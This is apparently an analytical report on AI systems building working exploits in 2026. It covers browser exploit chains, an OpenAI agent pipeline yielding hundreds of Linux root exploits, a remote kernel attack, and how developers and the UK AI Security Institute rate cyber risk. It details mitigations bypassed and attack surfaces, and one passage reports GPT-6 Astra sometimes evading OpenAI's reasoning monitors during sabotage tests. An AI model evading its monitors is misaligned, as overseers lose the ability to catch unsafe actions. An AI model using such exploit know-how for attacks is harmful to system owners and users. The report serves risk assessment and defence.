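The reward is informative because Google had a financial reason to be strict. SecurityWeek reported that Google had cut its payments for single flaws in April, some to a tenth of their earlier level. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* gives the new base reward for a memory-safety flaw as $500, with more for flaws that are easier to reach or exploit. On 13 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* that Google was quadrupling the base rates for such flaws. That would raise the $500 reward to $2,000, so a full chain would still earn as much as 125 flaws at the base rate. Google evidently thinks it can learn something from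 a demonstrated chain that it can't learn from many separate reports.

Google also designed the April rules to favour flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security. The first full-chain reward then went to a researcher working with AI agents.

Outsiders know much more about Anthropic's Chrome chain than they did about the browser exploits Anthropic announced in April, when it published hashes and named no browser. They know which parts of Chrome had the flaws and which version fixed them. But they still depend on Anthropic for the answer to the main question, whether one model joined those flaws into a working attack.

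| Question | XBOW's Chrome chain | Anthropic's Chrome chain |
|---|---|---|
| Were the flaws real? | Google fixed all three | Google fixed them, and it credits Anthropic and Claude with several other flaws |
| Did the complete attack work? | Google paid its full-chain reward | Anthropic says so |
| Which model built it? | GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI confirms | An unnamed internal model |
| What did people do? | XBOW describes the roles in general terms | Anthropic mentions "initial prompting" and "little human involvement" |

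Krčmář notes in *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* that no independent repetition of Anthropic's tests has been documented. Nobody outside the company can attempt one while the model is unreleased. If Anthropic shared the finished exploit, an outsider could test it on an old version of Chrome, but that would not show who wrote which parts.

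The other three cases vary in how much outsiders can confirm. Apple credits Anthropic and Claude for specific fixes. The public record of the Windows flaw does not identify who found it, and The Hacker News found no public record of the Android fix.

The Pwn2Own hacking contest provides a stricter public check. In Berlin in May 2026, its organisers confirmed an attack by the researcher Orange Tsai that escaped the sandbox of Microsoft Edge, a browser built on the same code as Chrome, and paid $175,000 for it. Tsai (2026), in *The Last Proof of Human Craft*, describes the chain as made entirely without AI. It used only logic errors, so defences against memory corruption did not block it. A skilled person can therefore still build a full chain without a model, and the case that AI mattered in XBOW's chain rests on how quickly one researcher could build it.

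Anthropic's result is probably real. Google's patches and credits make it very likely that Anthropic knew of many serious Chrome flaws, and XBOW had already shown that a public model could, with direction, help turn such flaws into an exploit chain. It is unclear how much Anthropic's model did without help.

### How much does human direction matter?

XBOW's chain may show what XBOW can do, with GPT-5.6 Sol only as its tool. OpenAI's tests give this view some support. In evaluations on Chromium and Firefox, GPT-5.6 Sol identified bugs and exploit primitives but "did not autonomously produce a functional full-chain exploit" under the conditions tested. OpenAI concluded that the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish.

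The same model produced no full chain when OpenAI left it to work alone, but XBOW used it to build one in six days. Human direction is an obvious explanation, but XBOW may also have spent more on each attempt, and its system of parallel agents with separate goals is partly a harness, which other people could copy or automate. Still, XBOW's staff chose the targets and decided which flaws fit together, which are among the hardest parts of building a chain.

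Another team, Calif, had reached a similar view in July. Its *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes a Chrome exploit chain built with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, and lists where people did better and where the models did. Calif calls its choice of what information to give the models "the decisive factor" in finding the flaws. It asked the models for a shortlist of exploitable bugs, then discussed each candidate with them before accepting or rejecting it. Calif also says people did better at moving the exploit from V8's command-line program to the real browser, a job it had tried leaving to Claude. Tests like ExploitBench stop at the engine, so their results don't show whether a model can do this step.

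These accounts show that people mattered, but the models may still have contributed a lot. One way to judge a model's contribution is to keep the person the same and change the model, and Hacktron's researcher came close to doing this. In the spring, keeping Claude Opus on course through a Chrome exploit had been "exhausting". Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit* describes a similar test that the researcher ran three months later with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra built a complete exploit for the renderer of a recent Chrome with "limited nudges". It divided the work among subagents and checked its assumptions before acting on them.

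The two tests were not identical, and an attacker with a renderer exploit still has to escape the process sandbox. But the same person guided the models in both tests, so better guidance probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The newer model could do more of the technical work with less supervision.

Human direction therefore weakens the evidence for autonomy much more than the evidence for technical ability. If the agents did develop the stages of XBOW's exploit, as Dolan-Gavitt writes, then GPT-5.6 Sol could turn flaws into primitives and cross Chrome's boundaries, even though people told it which boundary to work on. The finds of 2024 and 2025 did not test that ability. XBOW's exploit does not show that the model could have planned the attack, recognised which of its own claims were wrong or chosen the right pieces to join.

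How much this distinction matters to defenders depends on the attacker. A team that already employs exploit writers can supply the judgement itself, so XBOW's result probably means that it could build more chains in less time. The distinction matters much more for people without that expertise. They would need a model that can decide which flaws to pursue, or at least work with poor instructions, and XBOW's experiment tested neither.

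Anthropic's chain would be the better evidence of autonomy if "little human involvement" means what it appears to. But even one sentence telling a model to look at FedCM, or to find a way to leak addresses before trying anything else, could save days of searching. A list of prompts like the one Calif published for its FreeBSD exploits would let readers judge how much of the Chrome chain was the model's own work.

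## October and November 2026: working exploits for the Linux kernel

In April, Claude Mythos Preview could take over a Linux machine from an ordinary account, but several thousand scans had produced no attack that worked over the network. By early November, AI systems had produced a remote attack and hundreds of local ones. OpenAI reported 948 kernel flaws, each with a working exploit. In the last of the five attacks published in October, Anthropic's unreleased model ran commands as root on a Linux server without logging in.

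### OpenAI's pipeline

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a pipeline in which groups of AI agents pass their results from one stage to the next. In one run on the Linux kernel, the agents found flaws, exploited them and drafted fixes for $1.2 million in API fees. Amprazis (2026), in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*, reports that the run took 30 hours. That is about $40,000 an hour, so many agents must have been working at once.

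The table combines the descriptions in Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, and OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026).

| Stage | What the agents did | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Picked the parts of the kernel most worth auditing | 2.8 million lines, about 7% of the code |
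| Analysis | Read those parts and flagged suspicious logic | Candidate flaws |
| Validation | Tried to reproduce each candidate in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 flaws |
| Exploitability assessment | Built exploits and ran them against the kernel's defences | 948 exploits that give root, 291 that leak information |
| Patching | Drafted fixes | Candidate patches for people to review |

The scouts chose which code to examine, a decision people had made in much of the earlier work. Heelan picked ksmbd himself and gave o3 at most 12,000 lines of it, whereas the scouts selected more than 200 times as much code. OpenAI's staff still chose the kernel as the target, but that is a much weaker hint than naming a file or function.

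In the validation stage, an agent had to make a running kernel misbehave before a candidate could advance. This test did the sorting that Heelan had done by reading o3's reports. Human researchers then reviewed the findings before sending flaw reports and proposed fixes to the kernel's maintainers, according to an Axios story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026).

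### What "validated" means here

OpenAI writes that the pipeline "validated" 948 flaws, but 1,724 passed the stage called validation. An agent had triggered each of those 1,724 flaws, which is the second of the six steps of an attack. For the 948, an agent had also built a complete exploit that gives an ordinary user root access.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the 948 kernel flaws are separate. By contrast, Mythos Preview's 181 Firefox exploits had mostly used the same two flaws.

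If the 291 flaws that leaked information are separate from the 948, the agents built neither kind of exploit for the remaining 485. Some of these probably can't be exploited, and others may have been too difficult for the model. The leaks alone don't take over a system, but they could help other exploits get past KASLR.

The agents therefore exploited 55% of the flaws they had triggered. That is much higher than GPT-5.5's rate in May, when it exploited 22 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws, and only 8 with the defences on. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues gave every model a fixed set of flaws, while OpenAI's scouts could look for code likely to contain useful ones. A real attacker could also choose where to look, so the 55% is relevant to what an attacker could do, but it is not the chance that the model could exploit a kernel flaw picked at random.

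### Ordinary defences and a stricter kernel

OpenNET reports that the exploits worked on typical Linux distributions with four defences switched on: KASLR, SMEP, SMAP and hardened usercopy. SMEP and SMAP are processor features that keep the kernel out of a user program's memory. Hardened usercopy checks that data copied between the kernel and a program does not run past the end of a kernel object. These defences are common, and an exploit that can't get past them is of little use on a current machine.

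OpenAI also tried the exploits in the setup that Google uses for kernelCTF, a contest that pays for Linux kernel exploits. That setup is hardened and limits how much kernel code an ordinary user can reach. Twenty-one of the root exploits, about 2% of the total, worked there, as did 25 of the leaks.

The drop from 948 to 21 is one of the most useful results in the report. The agents had already beaten the standard defences, so most of the failures probably came from the smaller attack surface. An attacker cannot use a flaw in code they cannot call. If so, administrators may get more protection from switching off unneeded kernel features than from the standard mitigations. How many of the 948 threaten a particular machine also depends on its settings, including whether it restricts user namespaces.

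Even 21 is a lot for the contest, where entrants had demonstrated 26 root exploits in 2026. The comparison is loose, because the number of entries also depends on who takes part and what the rules reward. Still, one 30-hour run produced nearly as many exploits as specialists did in most of a year, on a target built to resist exploitation.

### Cost, model strength and new techniques

The bill comes to $1,279 per root exploit. OpenNET compares this with the $20,000 to $70,000 that the Pwn2Own and TyphoonPWN contests pay for such an exploit. However, a prize doesn't show how much an exploit costs to develop, and no contest would buy 948 of them. The bill also excludes the salaries of the people who designed the pipeline and reviewed its findings.

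The average is also a poor guide to the cost of a particular exploit. Dividing the total cost by the 21 exploits that worked in the kernelCTF setup gives about $58,000 each, which is within the range of the contest prizes. A run aimed at kernelCTF from the start would surely cost less per exploit, since the scouts could ignore code that is out of reach there. Still, the average was low largely because the run attacked the ordinary configuration, where far more code was within reach.

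Accounts differ on which model developed the exploits. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's announcement, credits GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November. Kovacs describes an unreleased cyber model, which also fits GPT-6 Cyber because the Linux report came out a day before that release. The older models may have handled some stages or served as a comparison. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) describes GPT-6 Cyber as a variant of GPT-6 Astra for authorised security work, available at first only to selected customers.

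With the same harness, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many. GPT-5.6 Sol was already capable enough for XBOW's researcher to build a Chrome chain with it in August. The gap is much smaller on ExploitGym, where the flaws are supplied. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% there, according to Bot Mutiny, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%.

A pipeline can magnify a modest improvement because the gains at each stage multiply. Suppose a newer model is 1.8 times as good as an older one at finding flaws, at triggering those it finds and at exploiting those it triggers. It will produce almost six times as many exploits (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8). Nobody has published such a breakdown for these two models, so this is only one possible explanation. Training for security work may also account for part of the gap, though on ExploitGym GPT-6 Cyber beat the general-purpose Astra by only about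 six percentage points.

OpenAI counts at least ten of the techniques in the exploits as previously unknown, according to the Axios story. The earlier successes on QuickJS and in ExploitGym had relied mostly on known gaps in the defences. A new technique matters more than a new flaw because it may work on other flaws after developers have fixed the first. Novelty is hard to establish, though, because companies and governments that buy exploits keep their methods secret and may already know techniques that have never been made public.

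### Anthropic's remote attack

According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), Anthropic's Linux attack runs commands as root over a network connection, with no login or user action, provided that the server is listening for multipath TCP connections. The attack uses CVE-2026-98432, which developers patched on 15 October. Antipov (2026), in *Claude нашёл дыру в Linux на 9,8 балла и научился получать root-доступ*, places the flaw in the kernel's network code and scores its severity at 9.8 out of 10.

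Mythos Preview had not managed this step in the spring, though not for lack of suitable flaws. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* describes a conference talk in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic presented several Linux buffer overflows that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, had found and that he considered remotely exploitable. "I have never found one of these in my life before," he said. Anthropic therefore had remote kernel flaws for about half a year without a remote kernel exploit, a clear example of the gap between finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

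KASLR accounts for much of that gap, because leaking addresses is much harder over a network than from a local program. How impressive Anthropic's exploit is depends partly on how it dealt with KASLR, which Mythos Preview did not have to bypass on FreeBSD.

Fewer machines are at risk because the attack requires multipath TCP. TCP carries most web traffic, and the multipath version lets one connection use several networks at once, such as a phone's Wi-Fi and its mobile link. On Linux, a program accepts multipath connections only if it opens a multipath listener. With an ordinary listener, the kernel uses plain TCP for every connection, even when the client offers multipath. A laptop that accepts no incoming connections has no listener to attack. An administrator can also turn multipath TCP off for the whole machine, and some distributions ship with it off.

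However, more machines may be exposed than the protocol's obscurity suggests. Many network services are written in the Go programming language, and since version 1.24, released in February 2025, programs written in Go request multipath listeners by default on Linux. An operator could therefore be running one without having chosen to. The score of 9.8 doesn't show how many machines are affected, because such scores rate the damage an attack could do where the faulty code is in use, not how widely it is used.

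As with the Chrome chain, Anthropic has not listed what people did at each step. A suggestion to look at multipath TCP would have helped a great deal, since it is a small and fairly new part of a kernel with about 40 million lines of code.

### Eighteen months after the ksmbd report

Heelan chose ksmbd partly because a remote attacker can reach it, so his experiment of May 2025 makes a natural baseline for both results.

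| | o3 on ksmbd, May 2025 | Anthropic's model, October 2026 | OpenAI's pipeline, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the code | Heelan | Unclear; Anthropic mentions "initial prompting" | Scout agents, within the kernel |
| False reports | About 50 for each true one | A working exploit rules one out | Agents tested candidates in virtual machines and dropped those that failed |
| Proof of triggering | None | The exploit itself | 1,724 flaws reproduced |
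| Proof of exploitation | None | Commands run as root | 948 root exploits, 21 of which also worked in the kernelCTF setup |
| Starting point | Remote | Remote, with no login | An account on the machine |

GPT-5.4, a much newer model than o3, exploited only one of ExploitGym's kernel flaws, so there is little reason to think that o3 could also have built an exploit if someone had given it a virtual machine.

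### From a web page to the kernel

OpenAI's 948 exploits all require an attacker who can already run programs on the Linux machine. None of them would let a malicious web page take over the machine, because a web page can only run JavaScript inside a sandboxed renderer.

An attacker could close that gap in two ways. The first is to break out through the browser process, as XBOW's and Anthropic's Chrome attacks did by other methods on Windows and macOS. The attacker's code would then have roughly the same permissions as the person using the browser, and many of the 948 flaws could give it root access. In such an attack, exploiting the browser is now harder than exploiting the kernel.

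The other way is to attack the kernel directly from inside the renderer, without needing to find an escape through the browser. Chrome's system call filter makes this harder. The kernelCTF result suggests that a restriction like this could rule out most of the 948, but the two environments restrict different things, so the number left for a renderer could be higher or lower than 21.

Local flaws are most dangerous on machines where strangers can already run code. Bugcrowd's example is Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that Xint Code, an AI system from the security company Theori, found in about an hour from a single prompt. A public 732-byte exploit gains root on Ubuntu, Red Hat and other distributions, and it doesn't depend on a race condition. Bugcrowd puts the highest risk on clusters where several customers' programs share one kernel, on shared servers that build and test software, and on the sandboxes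 in which AI agents run code. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, the damage stays inside that machine. Operators who already block the affected kernel feature can patch at their normal pace.

### The maintainers' workload

Kernel maintainers were struggling with AI-assisted reports before OpenAI's run. In September, TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reported that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had published a graph showing a steep rise in kernel CVEs. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers calling themselves "completely overwhelmed".

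CVE counts somewhat exaggerate the danger, because the kernel project assigns a CVE number to almost any fix that might affect security, even if no one has shown that the flaw is exploitable. But they are a fair guide to the workload. In 30 hours, OpenAI's pipeline reproduced almost as many flaws as the project now catalogues for a whole release, and releases come out every nine or ten weeks.

OpenAI says that maintainers are moving quickly to patch the flaws. The pipeline generated patches, but a patch protects users only after a maintainer has accepted it and they have installed it, so it is inaccurate to say, as some headlines did, that the AI had fixed or patched nearly 1,000 flaws. A generated patch may also be inadequate, as Heelan's own fix for the Kerberos flaw was. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) announced that the company wanted to speed up patching as well as discovery, but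 someone who understands the code still has to check each change.

A report with a working exploit at least avoids the kind of argument over severity caused by the ksmbd flaw that o3 found. It also helps maintainers choose which of 1,724 flaws to fix first.

A third of the flaws were already under public discussion, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If that third refers to the 948, about 630 were new to the public, so the pipeline found fewer zero-days than the headline number, though its record of writing exploits is unaffected. Such a large overlap gives maintainers more work matching reports of the same flaw. Attackers could also read about some 300 exploitable flaws before the fixes had reached users' machines, and a model in the pipeline had already written such exploits for about $1,300 apiece.

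## How developers and evaluators turn these results into risk ratings

Before releasing a model, its developer must decide who may use it and how much help with security work it should give them. That decision depends heavily on whether the model can build exploits or only find flaws, because someone who gets only a flaw from the model still needs an exploit writer to attack anyone. Some developers have therefore written down in advance which cyber abilities would call for stronger safeguards.

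### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels of cyber capability, "High" and "Critical", and a model can reach each level in either of two ways. The table's description of High comes from OpenAI's December 2025 summary, and its description of Critical comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Level | One way to reach it | The other way |
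|---|---|---|
| High | Develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" | "Meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites |
| Critical | Find flaws and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human intervention | Devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", given only a broad goal |

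The left-hand route requires exploits at both levels, so a model could not qualify that way by finding flaws alone. Big Sleep's 19 browser flaws from 2025 would not have been enough, and neither would a larger number. The other route to High is looser, because a model might assist an intrusion by writing malicious software or mapping a network. A High rating therefore doesn't imply that the model can build exploits.

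The first definition of Critical requires that there be no human intervention. People directed XBOW's agents when the agents built the Chrome chain in August 2026, so that attack would not meet the definition, although it would do a victim just as much harm. The second definition does not mention zero-days, so a model could meet it by stealing passwords and abusing badly set permissions, as long as the strategy was new and the target was hardened.

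The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework placed a model at its cyber level if the model helped with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Finding flaws could in principle meet that definition if attackers could exploit them. Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold, but it listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, with the discovery of new zero-day exploit chains as one example.

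### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to a limited group of companies and open-source developers under Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues explained at the time that defenders needed to start securing important systems before similar models became widely available. That reason would also apply to a model that was very good at finding flaws but couldn't build full exploits.

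In May, Cheng and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that "what concerned us most" was its ability to turn them into primitives and combine those into complete attacks. They called its skill at developing exploits one of the main reasons for the model's careful release.

Anthropic's February release of its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, fits this account because the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

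Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for ways to run code on a remote system, left it overnight, and found a complete exploit in the morning. How worrying this is depends on how often it works and how well defended the targets are. If it works even occasionally against well-defended targets, lack of expertise will stop far fewer would-be attackers.

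Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, developers can't prevent this ability by leaving exploit writing out of training, so they have to test each new model for it.

Cheng and colleagues expected models of this level to become widely available within six to twelve months, but it seems to have taken less time. In May, Mythos Preview had demonstrated about 60% of the abilities tested by ExploitBench. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, scored 78.5%. The two results may come from different settings, and OpenAI's safeguards limit what ordinary customers can do with GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the restriction on Mythos Preview probably gave defenders a head start of a few months at most.

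### OpenAI's ratings before Astra

In 2025, OpenAI tracked its models' progress partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model typically has to break into a small prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. These challenges are usually far easier than attacking a current browser, so even a perfect score would have been weak evidence that a model had reached the Critical level.

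The scores led OpenAI to plan, by December 2025, as though each new model might reach the High level. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Chromium and Firefox. Working alone, the model found bugs and built exploit primitives but never completed a full exploit chain, and OpenAI rated it High. This is the clearest case of a missing exploit being used as evidence of safety. The reasoning was sound within its limits, because the first definition of Critical requires functional exploits made without human help, and the model had not produced one for a whole browser.

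GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, and by 7 August XBOW had used it to build an exploit chain that Google paid for. This is consistent with the rating, since XBOW's staff directed the work, but it shows a weakness in using unaided tests to judge misuse. A criminal group or government that wanted a browser exploit could also have people direct the model, so developers also need to know what the model and a skilled team can do together.

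Anthropic's similar reassurance became outdated just as quickly. In March it wrote that Claude was not yet writing full-chain exploits, and in April it announced a model that, by its account, had helped build one. A failed test is evidence about one model under one set of conditions. Both companies had a much stronger model within about two months.

On 7 August, the day XBOW finished its chain, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on early test results and expert assessments. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it worked as an agent, including in training.

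### What moved GPT-6 Astra to "Critical"

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Part of the evidence came from tests on V8, where Astra had a perfect ExploitBench score and did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on recent flaws. The more direct evidence came from expert-led assessments in which Astra attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

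Astra built a full browser exploit chain from previously unknown flaws. When the browser opened an HTML file, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the machine. Astra also found several flaws in the operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary account to root. The discoveries of 2024 and 2025 had not tested whether a model could do either.

It is less clear that these attacks satisfy every part of the definition. The first definition of Critical requires exploits for "many" systems, but in its announcement OpenAI described one browser chain and one operating system chain, without naming the targets. The definition also rules out human intervention, while OpenAI explained the rating by saying that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step". That wording would allow a person to guide some steps, and OpenAI did not make clear in the announcement what the experts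 contributed.

An outside test gives another reason for doubt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes work that the security company Irregular did with OpenAI. Irregular's FrontierCyber test sets objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra completed 86 of the 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
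| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None | None |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Astra's successes were still serious. It found a memory flaw in the latest release of a widely used database and built an exploit that ran code with the database server's privileges. It also exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine to run its own code, though the browser's content sandbox was switched off.

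Irregular concluded that the abilities it saw "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while OpenAI reported successful attacks on targets it called hardened. Both could be true, because Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have given Astra more time or better directions. The two accounts are good evidence that Astra could build complete attacks on some hardened systems, but weaker evidence that it could do so on many.

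OpenAI still had good reason to choose the higher rating, Critical. Mistakenly rating the model High could put a very capable attack tool in the wrong hands, which would be worse than some delay and inconvenience from an unnecessary Critical rating.

OpenAI released Astra despite the rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers. It also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

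A Critical rating therefore describes what the model can do, and the decision to release it depends on how well the safeguards work. One of those safeguards monitors the model's written reasoning. According to the system card, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to do certain sabotage tasks.

### The UK's hardest simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gave the rating outside support. The institute is a government body that tests advanced models, partly on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network with a deliberately planted route in. The new range, *Zero Energy*, had stronger defences and no planted route.

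Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details for its Windows systems. They had to gain administrator control of the systems in the research division by recovering a code derived from the administrator's password. The institute gave them only this objective.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
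|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute observed the two Astra models forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned from different systems, and building or repairing their own tools. The work drew on knowledge of cryptography and the internals of operating systems and network protocols. The institute had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges.

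Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. A Windows defence that protects login secrets was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September onwards.

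The models also had more access at the start than the institute intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold.

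Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on this network. If the true success rate were 78%, twelve in a row would happen only about one time in twenty. But all twelve were attacks on the same small network, so they don't show how often the model would succeed on others.

The institute thinks the result supports the Critical rating, and Thesis9 links the result to the second definition, which is a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target, starting from a broad goal. The extra access weakens that support somewhat because it let the models skip part of the break-in.

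The result is much weaker evidence about browsers and kernels, because a model could be good at attacking networks but bad at exploiting browsers and kernels. An attacker on a network can try many machines and use any route that works, including a weak protocol or an account with too many permissions. An attacker in a Chrome renderer has to cross particular boundaries, which requires flaws of the right kind and a way past mitigations designed to stop memory corruption.

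The network test is better evidence of autonomy, however, because the institute knows that nobody helped the models. People directed XBOW's agents, and Anthropic has said little about the prompts behind its own Chrome chain. Thesis9 reports that, according to the institute, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. In the next version of the range, the institute plans to run separate tests for models that start outside the network and models that already have a foothold in it.
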